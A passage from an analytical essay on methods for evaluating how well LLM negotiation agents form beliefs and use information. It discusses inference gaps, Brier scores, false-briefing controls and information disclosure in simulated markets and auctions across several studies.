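Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding from an inference gap near zero that the agent's beliefs were good, because correct beliefs may be worth little against some counterparts. For example, when a counterpart reacts strongly to the agent's recent offers, knowing its fixed type may not be enough to find the best response.

An error in the buyer's belief matters only when correcting it would change the offer. In the one-offer example, an offer of 20 is best whenever the buyer is more than 60% sure that the limit is 20. A buyer that puts the probability at 65% when it is really 80% still makes the right offer, so its inference gap is zero even though its belief is off by 15 percentage points. A belief of 55% leads the buyer to offer 40, and correcting it raises the buyer's average gain after that message from 30 to 40.

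The agents' stated beliefs in the standard test were not very accurate. Opus 4.7's estimates of the reservation price were off by 11.8 points on average, nearly half the width of a typical bargaining range. Some of that error was unavoidable, but the model's inference share of 1% does not show how much.

GPT-4o-mini is a clearer case, because it had the most to learn about the reservation price and yet its inference gap was −6%. Its estimates were off by 21.5 points, while the average errors of nine other models ranged from 10.6 to 12.6. The most likely explanation for the negative gap is that the model could not use the posterior, not that its inference was good, which fits with its failure to benefit from the true type.

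To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator can calculate what the posterior is worth to a perfect player. In the one-offer example, it is worth 5. If the posterior is worth almost nothing, the evaluator can learn little about the agent from a small inference gap. If it is worth a lot but the agent gains nothing from it, the agent either already had good beliefs or failed to use the better ones. The agent's stated beliefs can help the evaluator decide which. The summary may also have left out something the agent needed.

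The agent's own moves also determine how much evidence the posterior is based on. GPT-4o-mini walked away from almost half of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. An agent that leaves after one counter-offer receives a posterior based on very little evidence. A better player would have stayed and learned more, but the formula counts the loss from leaving early under uncertainty or control, not inference.

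### What the extra information includes

The inference gap can also be too large, because the posterior uses the hidden tone labels and the parameters of the counterpart's family, neither of which the agent sees. In the Adversarial family, 80% of counterparts are aggressive, so the posterior starts at 80%. A perfect reasoner that did not know the family would start at about 41%, the average over all six families. An agent that reads "80% aggressive" in its first summary has effectively learned something about the family.

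Part of the 18% inference share for Grok and Opus 4.6 may therefore come from this extra knowledge rather than from correcting their mistakes. The effect may be small, since GPT-5 gained nothing measurable when the evaluator named the family. But GPT-5 had to work out what the family implied, while the posterior already includes those implications. A fairer posterior would treat the family as unknown too. With six families and about 300 types, the calculation would cover about 1,800 combinations instead of about 300.

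The reference policy also has access to the simulator's formulas, which the description of the agent's three conditions does not include. Some of what looks like poor control may therefore be ignorance of the rules. GPT-5's gain from the formulas in the disclosure experiment is equivalent to about 0.9 points on the scale used here, compared with Opus 4.7's entire shortfall of 3.9 points. Giving the agent the formulas in every condition would remove this advantage and make the agent's remaining losses easier to interpret.

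The true-type condition has a different problem. It reveals the reservation price, which Zhang and colleagues treat as leakage in their other experiment. In this one, that disclosure determines the size of both the uncertainty gap and the control gap.

An evaluator can make the uncertainty gap more informative by revealing the type in two steps, first urgency and stance, then the reservation price. In the disclosure experiment, GPT-5 gained far more from the reservation price than from urgency and stance. If other strong agents behave the same way, most of their uncertainty gap comes from not knowing the reservation price, which a real counterpart would keep secret.

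## Checking whether the agent believes and uses what it is told

An agent that gains nothing from a briefing may have ignored it, or may have believed it but bargained as before. Final results look the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to check what the agent believed after the briefing and what it then offered.

In the earlier one-offer game, a signal of "20" that is right 80% of the time should make the buyer 80% sure that the seller's limit is 20 rather than 40. Offering 20 is best only if the buyer is more than 60% sure of this.

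| How sure the buyer says it is that the limit is 20 | Offer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | It believes the signal and acts on it |
| 80% | 40 | It believes the signal but does not act on it |
| 50% | 40 | It did not take in the signal, and its offer fits its belief |
| 50% | 20 | Something affects its offers that its report leaves out |

The two buyers that offer 40 earn the same amount, yet one needs a clearer briefing and the other needs practice in choosing offers.

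### Scoring beliefs against the truth

The simplest way to learn what an agent believes is to ask. TERMS-Bench does so in every round. For stance, the agent reports a probability for each of the three possibilities, and Zhang and colleagues grade the report with the Brier score mentioned earlier:

Brier score = ½ × sum over the three stances of (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the true stance and 0 for the other two. Lower scores are better. If an agent reports 70% aggressive, 20% neutral and 10% conciliatory, its score is ½ × (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.07 when the counterpart is aggressive and ½ × (0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1²) = 0.57 when the counterpart is neutral.

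This score rewards honesty. An agent that holds those beliefs and reports them can expect a score of 0.23. If it instead claimed to be certain that the counterpart was aggressive, it would score 0 in 70% of cases and 1 in the rest, for a worse average of 0.30.

An agent that always reported one third for each stance would score 0.333 without reading anything, and lower scores are better. Zhang and colleagues publish separate stance scores for ten language models. Only Grok 4.20 (0.324), Claude Opus 4.7 (0.325) and GLM-5.1 (0.326) beat 0.333, each by less than the margin of error. The stance each model rated most likely was correct 39% to 46% of the time, while always guessing "aggressive" would have been correct about 41% of the time. The models' reports therefore contain almost no information about stance. The exact posterior's score is not published, so it is unclear how much a perfect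 reasoner would have known.

The average of the errors in reservation price, urgency and stance can also mislead when comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a worse average than GPT-4o-mini (0.271 versus 0.251), but its estimates of the reservation price were closer, off by 11.7 points rather than 21.5. Gemini did badly on urgency, which matters much less than the reservation price when choosing an offer. A good average also doesn't guarantee a good price, since Grok 4.20 had the lowest average error of all 13 models but finished in the lower half on surplus share.

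Zhang and colleagues also report that the frontier models' beliefs did not improve over the ten rounds and in some cases got worse. I would not draw strong conclusions from that trend.

The averages for later rounds cover only the negotiations still open, which are likely to be the harder ones. Comparing the errors in rounds 1 and 4 of the same episodes would remove this problem.

### Asking without changing the game

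Asking an agent to state its beliefs can change the behavior those beliefs are meant to explain. An agent that must estimate the seller's limit before every offer may bargain more carefully than one that only names a price. A weak model may bargain worse because it has one more thing to write. TERMS-Bench asks for beliefs in every condition, so the request cannot by itself create a difference between two conditions. But it could shrink a difference by prompting uninformed agents to consider things they would otherwise have learned to consider only from a briefing.

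An evaluator can ask an agent what it believes without affecting its later moves by copying the conversation after a move, asking the question in the copy, and then discarding the copy. Running some episodes with the question in the original conversation and some without it would also show how much the question changes the agent's play.

Neither method proves that the agent used the belief it reported. A language model can estimate the seller's limit when asked, even if it chose its last offer without taking that limit into account.

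### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an evaluator can look for beliefs there instead of asking the agent about them. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, did this with agents negotiating car purchases. A language model extracted beliefs from the reasoning, such as "the seller wants a higher price". A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and got the direction of the preference right.

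Some agents received a list of the other side's priorities. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. In one episode, the buyer named the seller's top three priorities in its reasoning before anyone had made an offer. But the prompt repeated the list every turn, so a high score mainly shows that the agent read it. The uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is more impressive because they could rely only on the conversation.

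An agent's written reasoning may not determine its offers. A seller might write that the buyer cares about fast delivery and then cut the price, as it would have done anyway. It might also respond to something it never mentions in its reasoning. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can test this by editing the reasoning, for example by changing "the buyer wants fast delivery" to "the buyer wants a low price", then letting the model continue, and repeating this many times. If the offers stay the same, that sentence probably had little influence on them.

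### Ten contract terms and a list of priorities

The Salesforce study examined each step from briefing to belief to offer. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each side's score was a weighted sum of the terms, with new random weights in each trial. The researchers rescaled the scores so that each side's worst possible contract scored 0 and its ideal contract scored 1. Each side's walk-away point was also 0.

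Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, giving a list of the other side's priorities to neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. The list sorted these priorities into critical, important and flexible, without giving the exact weights. Qwen3-235B played both sides in the main experiment, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in a replication. Both models date from 2025.

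| Who had the other side's list | Qwen3 buyer | Qwen3 seller | Qwen3, no deal | DeepSeek buyer | DeepSeek seller | DeepSeek, no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

Giving the seller the list helped the buyer. With Qwen3, the buyer's score rose by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference, and the seller's fell by 0.044. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer's score rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by 0.016. Neither seller's loss is clearly larger than chance could produce, but there is no sign that the list helped either seller.

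These averages cover only the trials that ended in a deal. (The published standard errors would be larger if every failure were included as a zero.) If failures count as zero, Qwen3's buyer no longer gains when the seller is informed. Its average goes from 0.566 to 0.561, and the seller's falls from 0.388 to 0.314. DeepSeek's buyer still gains 0.069. Qwen3's result changes because 22 of its negotiations failed in this condition, compared with 13 when neither side had a list, and an increase of that size could be chance.

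### Concessions without a return

To see why sellers failed to profit, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, using two measures. The concession measure adds up the movement towards what the agent thinks the other side wants:

concession = sum over the terms mentioned in the agent's reasoning of max(0, *d* × change in the offer)

Here *d* is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of the term and −1 if it believes the other side wants less. Own gain is the average movement on the agent's top priorities, with movement that favors the agent counted as positive.

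Suppose a seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery. It cuts the price and the delivery time by 10% of their ranges, so its concession is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The seller's own top priorities are a high price, a low trade-in value and selling a sedan. If it changes nothing else, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0 + 0)/3 = −0.03. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 30% of the range, it gets something in return for its concession, and its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.07.

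Own gain was usually close to zero or negative in turns with a concession. With Qwen3, it was lowest for the informed side, whether buyer or seller. DeepSeek's sellers also had negative own gains in every condition, but these were about as low when neither side had a list.

A negative own gain is not always a mistake. An agent that opens with an ambitious offer has to make concessions to get a deal, and in a negotiation over price alone, every concession has a negative own gain. The measure also does not count what the agent gains when the other side returns a favour one turn later.

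The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the Qwen3 buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who got their way, on average within $1,000. These terms together made up more than half of the buyer's score, and price only 17%, so the sellers gave away what mattered most to the buyer and got nothing for it in the price. They did this even when neither side had a list.

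### The pull of the first price

In 123 sales of sedans, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price depended heavily on the first price anyone mentioned and little on the weights that the buyer and seller placed on price. An agent that cares a lot about price should be willing to give up other terms for a better price, so the weak effect of the weights suggests that the agents made few trades of this kind.

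But the agents chose their own opening prices, so this comparison cannot prove that the opening price caused the final one. An experiment in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* gives stronger evidence because the researchers set the seller's first price for a camera. Lowering it from $550 to $520 reduced the average final price by $12.50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, $14.80 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the buyer opened, the two Pro models paid even less, while Flash paid slightly more. These models are now old, but the design would work with any agent.

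### More than a list

The informed agents in the Salesforce study received the list along with instructions to treat the other side's critical items as leverage, demand something in return for every concession, and leave the other side just enough to accept. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the list and the instructions. The instructions make the sellers' generosity more surprising, but they may also have caused some of the failed deals. Every agent's prompt also stressed that reaching a deal was important, which may have encouraged them all to make concessions.

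Cosentino and colleagues also set a very demanding standard for using information well. They argue that a strategic agent would push its counterpart down to its walk-away point. But the list did not reveal that point, and the counterpart was a language model that could refuse. Nobody can calculate what the best player would have earned with the list, so a small gain does not prove that the agent wasted the information.

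The agents clearly used the information to find contracts that were better for the pair, but the informed side did not reliably get more for itself. A contract is Pareto-efficient if no other contract would make one side better off without hurting the other. When both Qwen3 agents had lists, the average distance from the nearest efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053, a drop of several times the standard error. DeepSeek's fell from 0.109 to 0.074.

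### A template for trading

Cosentino and colleagues then tested whether the agents only needed more structure. Before each offer, both sides had to fill in a template naming a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

| Both sides have lists | Distance from efficient contract | Distance from Nash solution | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
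| Qwen3, no template | 0.053 | 0.228 | 13% |
| Qwen3, template | 0.058 | 0.207 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no template | 0.074 | 0.221 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1, template | 0.066 | 0.195 | 13% |

The Nash solution, a common standard for a balanced bargain, is the contract that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. The template made no clear difference to either distance, nor did it help the uninformed agents.

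In one exchange that illustrates the problem, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade by itself, but the seller's reversed the change the buyer had asked for.

Cosentino and colleagues describe the fall in Qwen3's deal rate, from 87% to 80%, as substantial, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Without lists or a template, 13% of negotiations failed in the first experiment and 5% in this one, although the conditions were the same. Both sides used the template, so the experiment could not show whether the template gives an agent an advantage over an opponent without it.

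### Stating what someone knows and acting on it

Other researchers have found a similar gap outside negotiation. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. In repeated games such as rock, paper, scissors, a model can predict that its partner will keep playing rock and still fail to keep playing paper. Riemer and colleagues found that leading open models of the time often had this problem, even with very simple partners.

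*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short stories. In one, a shopper picks up a closed can of crisps that, unknown to her, contains mould. GPT-4o almost always correctly said that such a person did not know about the problem. But it correctly predicted what the person would do next only 49.5% of the time, and correctly judged whether the behaviour was reasonable only 15.3% of the time. When the researchers reminded the model of its own answer about what the person knew and prompted it to reason from there, these figures rose to 93.5% and 94.7%.

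That reminder worked far better than the trading template, perhaps because a story question needs only one more step of reasoning. A ten-term negotiation requires a plan that still works after the other side replies. The benefit also depends on how hard the fact is to use. GPT-5 could easily benefit from a reservation price because it only had to offer something close to it, but an agent given a list of priorities still has to work out what to offer.

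### Briefings that are wrong or useless

A true briefing cannot show whether an agent uses judgement or just obeys. If the evaluator correctly tells a buyer that the seller's limit is 40, the buyer will offer about 40 whether it checks this against the seller's behaviour or simply accepts it. To tell the difference, the evaluator needs briefings that the agent should not follow.

Suppose the evaluator tells the buyer that the limit is 25 when it is really 40. An obedient buyer keeps offering 25. The seller can never accept, and from round 5 it has at least a 50% chance of walking out after each such offer. A more careful buyer notices the refusals. If the limit were 25, a neutral Candid seller with an urgency of 0.5 would refuse that offer four times in a row only 15% of the time. A buyer that starts 80% sure of the briefing, and otherwise expects a higher limit, should be only about 38%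 sure after four refusals and should then raise its offer.

If the briefing overstates the seller's limit, the buyer should reject it even sooner. Suppose the evaluator says the limit is 55 and the seller then asks for 52. The briefing must be wrong, because this seller never goes below its limit. A buyer that still offers 55 is ignoring the seller's prices.

The evaluator also needs a briefing of the same length with no useful content, such as the price rules of an unrelated market. This control would help explain why GPT-4o-mini did worse after receiving the simulator's formulas. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it. If so, the irrelevant briefing should lower its score by a similar amount. If only the real formulas lower its score, the model is probably misapplying them.

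| Briefing | Agent that ignores it | Agent that obeys it | Agent that weighs it | Agent distracted by any extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True limit | No change | Large gain | Large gain | Loss |
| Limit that is too low | No change | Most deals fail | Slow start, then recovery | Loss |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | No change | No change | No change | Loss |

An agent that obeys a false briefing isn't necessarily showing poor judgement, because it usually has good reason to believe what its company states as plain fact. It is fairer to tell the agent which source the information came from and how often that source is wrong. In the one-offer game, an obedient buyer follows both the 80% signal and the 55% signal, though it should ignore the latter. Following the 55% signal reduces its average gain from 30 to 28.75. That loss would take many episodes to detect, so the evaluator should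 compare offers rather than earnings.

False briefings also differ from lies told by the opponent. In the deceptive markets of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, either side may misrepresent facts such as product quality. This tests whether an agent is too trusting of an opponent with an obvious motive to lie. An agent could be good at spotting such lies and still accept any mistake in its own briefing.

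The Salesforce study could have used a similar control by giving each seller a list of priorities from a buyer in a different trial. The length, format and advice would have stayed the same, and only the priorities would have been wrong. If buyers had gained just as much, the information in the list could not have been the reason. Another condition with the advice but no list would have shown the effect of the advice alone.

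### When tone costs the agent money

An agent can also misuse the information in its counterpart's messages. Zhang and colleagues define the cue penalty as the agent's average surplus share against Candid and Expressive counterparts, whose tone is informative, minus its average share against Taciturn and Strategic ones, whose tone is not. An agent that understood tone should have a positive cue penalty, but all 13 models had a negative one.

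Zhang and colleagues report losses ranging from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but their detailed results list a larger loss of 0.072 for GPT-5.5. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero for nine of the 13 models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes their play brittle.

Their own baselines cast doubt on part of this. Besides the simple program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance with each offer, they tested versions that concede 10% and 1%. The published results for each family imply that the 1% and 10% programs earned about 0.03 and 0.04 less, respectively, against the counterparts with informative messages, while the 30% program did about equally well against both groups. None of the three programs can read messages, so tone cannot explain those losses. The families use different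 sets of episodes, so the Candid and Expressive episodes may have been harder. Because all 13 models played the same episodes, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be.

The penalty also shrank in the Amazon products version of the test, where results for the 11 models ranged from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.010. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a known market price makes agents less sensitive to tone, but the different set of episodes could also explain the smaller penalty. Playing each episode twice, once with an informative tone and once with a neutral one, would settle the question.

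Removing the messages is a better test because it keeps the counterpart family the same. This raised the average surplus share of all three models tested, though not always significantly. The largest gains were against Candid counterparts (0.075 for Grok 4.20 and 0.045 for Claude Opus 4.6) and Adversarial counterparts (0.060 for Grok and 0.065 for Claude). Against Strategic counterparts, Claude did slightly worse without messages. Each family had only about 40 episodes without messages, so none of these per-family differences is clearly larger than chance.

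The disclosure experiment is a cleaner comparison because it used the same hidden types with and without messages. Until the evaluator revealed the reservation price, GPT-5 did slightly better without messages and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse. Messages therefore seem to slightly hurt the performance of some models, but not all.

Removing messages for three models changed the average belief error by less than 0.011. If the messages affected the agents' offers, they did so without much changing the beliefs the agents reported, as with the buyer in the opening example whose report left something out.

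A direct test would keep the seller's price at 55.4, pair it with a warm message in one run and a tense message in another, and compare the buyer's next offers. In the Candid family, a warm tone suggests a conciliatory seller, which becomes more willing to accept when the buyer holds firm, so a buyer that raises its offer more after the warm message than after the tense one is responding in the wrong direction.

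## Tests in which the counterpart adapts

The methods described so far need a counterpart that follows the same rules whatever the agent knows. A person, a company or another AI agent may change its behaviour if it learns that the agent is well informed. It may refuse offers it would otherwise have accepted, which can lower the agent's score even if the agent plays perfectly.

### How knowing more can cost a seller money

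Suppose a seller owns an item whose quality is equally likely to be 0 or 100. The item is worth its quality to the seller and 1.2 times its quality to the buyer. If neither side knows the quality, the item is worth 50 on average to the seller and 60 to the buyer, so a price of 55 gives each an expected gain of 5.

Now suppose the seller finds out the quality, and the buyer knows this. At 55, the seller would keep a good item and sell only a worthless one, so the buyer should refuse. The buyer would have to pay at least 100 to get a good item, but the seller would accept that price for a worthless one too, so the buyer would be paying 100 for something worth 60 on average. They can no longer make a trade that benefits both, and the seller loses the expected gain of 5. Promising that the item is good does not help, because the owner of a worthless item would make the same promise.

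| Who knows the quality | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| The seller, but the buyer does not suspect it | 27.5 | −27.5 | 0 |
| The seller, and the buyer is aware of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, the buyer still pays 55. The seller gains 55 when the item is worthless and nothing when it is good. In the last row, the two sides trade only good items, at a price of 110.

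Jack Hirshleifer, in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), showed that information can be profitable for the person who holds it but worthless or harmful to society as a whole. If a perfect forecast reveals whose houses will burn down, and nobody has bought insurance yet, no insurer will cover those owners and nobody else will need cover. Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir, in *On the Value of Information in a Strategic Conflict* (1990), analysed what information is worth to the players of a game, where a player can be worse off for having information if the other players know about it.

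More information cannot hurt an optimal player against a fixed counterpart, because the player can ignore it. Here the buyer adapts, so a seller who ignores the information still loses the buyer. A perfect seller's average changes from 5 to either 27.5 or 0 depending on what the buyer believes, so neither change measures the seller's skill.

### Secret and announced disclosure

An evaluator can separate the effect of having information from the effect of being thought to have it. This takes four conditions that independently vary what the seller knows and what the buyer thinks the seller knows. The table gives the average gain of a perfect seller.

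| | Buyer thinks the seller is uninformed | Buyer thinks the seller is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller does not know the quality | 5 | 0 |
| Seller knows the quality | 27.5 | 0 |

If the buyer suspects nothing, the seller gains 22.5 by learning the quality. The seller then loses 27.5 when the buyer stops trusting it. An evaluator who informs the seller and tells the buyer so at the same time sees only the net change of −5, and could wrongly conclude that the seller handled the information badly.

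One of the four conditions requires a lie, since the buyer has to believe that an uninformed seller is informed. The evaluator can avoid the lie by informing the seller in a random half of the episodes and telling the buyer in every episode that the seller has a 50% chance of knowing the quality. The buyer's belief is then true and constant, so any difference in the seller's results comes from the information and the seller's use of it. But the result applies only to counterparts who believe there is a 50% chance that the seller is informed.

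Tests with secret disclosure are closer to those in earlier sections. A language-model counterpart may still infer from the agent's offers that the agent has extra information, but it would respond the same way to the same offers in any condition.

This means a well-informed agent must also hide what it knows. A buyer that has learned the seller's limit of 40 might offer 34, then 37, then 40, so that the last offer looks like a concession. Against the simulator described earlier, the buyer can repeat 40 until the seller gives in. A test with that simulator therefore cannot show whether an agent can hide its knowledge.

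Secrets are also hard to keep over repeated dealings. In the example, an uninformed seller always accepts 55, so a single refusal reveals that the seller knows the item is good. An informed seller refuses whenever the item is good, which is half the time, so the chance that it has revealed itself is 75% after two offers and 97% after five. Buying a worthless item reveals nothing, because half of all offers end that way with either kind of seller. A company that buys better market data for its agent may similarly find that the advantage shrinks once its suppliers notice, an effect that a test with new counterparts in every episode would not detect.

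### Full disclosure in a simulated market

Erdogan and colleagues studied what happens when everyone in a market learns everything. Besides the bargaining and trading games described earlier, they ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit of a good. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, simultaneously, with no revisions. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

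In the coarse condition, agents knew their own limit and how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost. In the full condition, they knew everyone's exact limits. Copies of one model played all six roles in 30 markets. The table shows their gains as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
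| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered the gains of all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and under either condition the markets would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. The losses came from pairs that did not trade because the buyer bid less than the seller asked. With exact limits, every model asked for more above its costs as a seller, and every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below its values as a buyer.

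Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If both submit 60, they trade, and neither could have done better by changing its own price alone. The same is true if both submit any other price from 40 to 80. Two well-informed agents therefore have to guess the same price without talking to each other. If the buyer bids 50 and the seller asks for 70, they don't trade, and they lose a gain of 40 that both knew was available. Agents that don't know the other side's limit may submit prices closer to their own limit to be safe, which makes a trade more likely.

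The results fit this explanation. A wide gap between value and cost leaves more prices to disagree about. In markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a wide gap, exact limits reduced the number of trades for nine models. Where that gap was narrow, they increased it for several models, including GPT-6 Sol.

A low score in these auctions does not identify which agent made the mistake, because a bid of 50 can be good if most sellers ask for 50 but bad if most ask for 70. Since the agents submit their prices simultaneously, an evaluator can still test a buyer against a fixed counterpart. The evaluator would collect the sellers' asking prices from many runs of the same market and calculate which bid would have earned the most against them. If the seller asks for 50 in half the runs and 60 in the other half, the buyer earns 15 on average by bidding 50 and 22.5 by bidding 60.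 A buyer that bids 50 loses 7.5 through its own choice. The asking prices have to come from the same information condition, since sellers ask for more when they know the buyers' limits.

The effect of disclosure also depends on which models play each other. Erdogan and colleagues ran mixed markets with all six possible pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the auctions, exact limits reduced the total gains of every pair by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points, including the three pairs with Gemini, which had benefited from exact limits when it played only against itself. These figures average over both role assignments, so they describe the market as a whole and not how much either model gained.

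Exact information can still be useful to a party that isn't trying to exploit it. In 30 of the markets for swapping two goods, Erdogan and colleagues added a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which took effect only if both agents privately accepted it. In direct negotiation, all four models did best when the agents knew only rankings. With a mediator, they did best when it knew the exact values, and the trades then came close to the maximum possible gain. Adding the mediator also introduced a different goal and changed how the agents communicated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the exact values to the mediator instead of the agents.

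### Equal copies and unequal splits

When two copies of one model bargain with each other, the average surplus share across both roles is always half the agreement rate, because each agreement divides the whole surplus between the copies. Exact limits raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, so its average surplus share rose from 0.40 to 0.50. This average doesn't measure how well the agents bargained within the agreements they reached.

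Erdogan and colleagues instead scored how evenly the two copies divided the surplus. Exact limits made Grok's agreements much less even, but that is not a sign of poor play. In the last message, an agent could only accept or refuse, so the agent that made the opening offer also made the final one. A selfish responder should accept any final offer that leaves it a small gain, since refusing earns nothing. If both players are perfectly selfish and know each other's limits, the opener can therefore refuse every earlier offer and claim almost the whole range.

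Grok's agents came fairly close to that prediction, since whichever side started took more than 80% of the gains. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 with the same information divided the gains almost evenly, with an average balance score of 0.92. A single agreement would get that score if the sides took about 64% and 36%. Neither result shows which model is the better negotiator, because Grok's large demands would lose deals with a counterpart that refuses unfair offers, and Opus's even splits would gain less than they could from a counterpart that accepts them.

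### Informing only one side

Erdogan and colleagues also tried informing one side at a time, in auctions with four models and 15 markets. All the agents knew the rankings, but only the buyers or only the sellers also learned the exact limits. In every model, informing one side raised that side's share of the gains. But a larger share can be worth less money if the total gains are smaller. For example, 60% of the gains in a market that achieves 70% of its potential is 42% of the maximum, while half the gains in a market that achieves 95% is 47.5%.

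Their bargaining comparison is harder to interpret. With only two messages, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses it. For all ten models, sellers who made the offer did better when they alone knew both sides' limits than when both sides knew only whether a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the offer, nine models' sellers did no better or did worse with the exact limits.

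A selfish seller that can only accept or refuse gains nothing from knowing the buyer's limit, because any price above its own cost beats no deal. It is therefore unsurprising that the information didn't help. Some sellers may have done worse because they refused offers that they now recognised as stingy. However, the buyers also no longer knew whether a profitable price existed, and may have offered less as a result. Comparing these sellers with sellers in a condition where neither side knew anything about the other would remove this difference in what the buyers knew.

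An early study, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), has a similar problem. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargained over one item, with the seller always starting. Some prompts told the agents to be patient, and others described them as busy and keen to close quickly. The researchers measured how far the price was from the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's limits, which converts directly into the seller's share of the surplus.

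| Seller knows the buyer's limit | Buyer knows the seller's limit | Instructions | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Impatient | 0.78 |
| Yes | Yes | Patient | 0.63 |
| No | Yes | Impatient | about 0.50 |

The buyer knew the seller's limit in both the first and last rows, but the seller knew how much the buyer could pay in only one of them. Without that knowledge, the seller's share fell by 0.28. Deng and colleagues conclude from these rows that language models can effectively exploit information that the other side lacks. The buyer may have exploited the seller's ignorance, or the seller may have asked for less because it had no target.

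To measure the value of the buyer's information, the researchers would have needed negotiations between impatient agents in which neither knew the other's limit. They ran negotiations in which neither side was informed, but they told those agents to be patient. Patience alone had changed the seller's share by 0.15 when both sides were informed. The result also differs in direction from that of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose informed agents did worse than uninformed ones with every model they tested. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both results could be right.

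Deng and colleagues also compared the prices with a prediction from Ariel Rubinstein's theory of bargaining. If both sides know each other's limits and the seller starts, its share should be

seller's share = (1 − *δ*ᵦ) / (1 − *δ*ₛ*δ*ᵦ)

The discount factors *δ*ᵦ and *δ*ₛ are the fractions of a gain's value that the buyer and seller keep when the gain arrives one round later. When both are equally patient, the formula becomes 1/(1 + *δ*). The impatient agents' share of 0.78 implies a discount factor of 0.28, and the patient agents' share of 0.63 implies 0.59.

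These estimates are not strong evidence that the agents bargain as the theory describes, because nobody gave the agents a discount factor and any share between 0.5 and 1 corresponds to some value of *δ*. The better test is whether the share stays the same when the buyer values the item more, as the formula implies. With the seller's limit at 1,000, the impatient agents' share was roughly stable when the buyer's limit was 2,000 or more, but not when it was lower.

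### A benchmark for players who respond to each other

When both sides adapt, researchers can still calculate a benchmark, but it has a different meaning. Liang and Xu used a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's and both sides update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and sells to customers for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller considers these equally likely. The researchers told both agents the discount factors, costs and odds, but not how to play. The main experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each playing against itself in 16 conditions, with 15 negotiations per condition.

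| | Language models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds to agree | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the maximum joint gain | 95.4% | 100% |
| The same share after discounting for delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models usually found good contracts but took more than twice as long as the equilibrium players. The strongest models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, and achieved 98.9% of the maximum gain before discounting. The weakest took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%.

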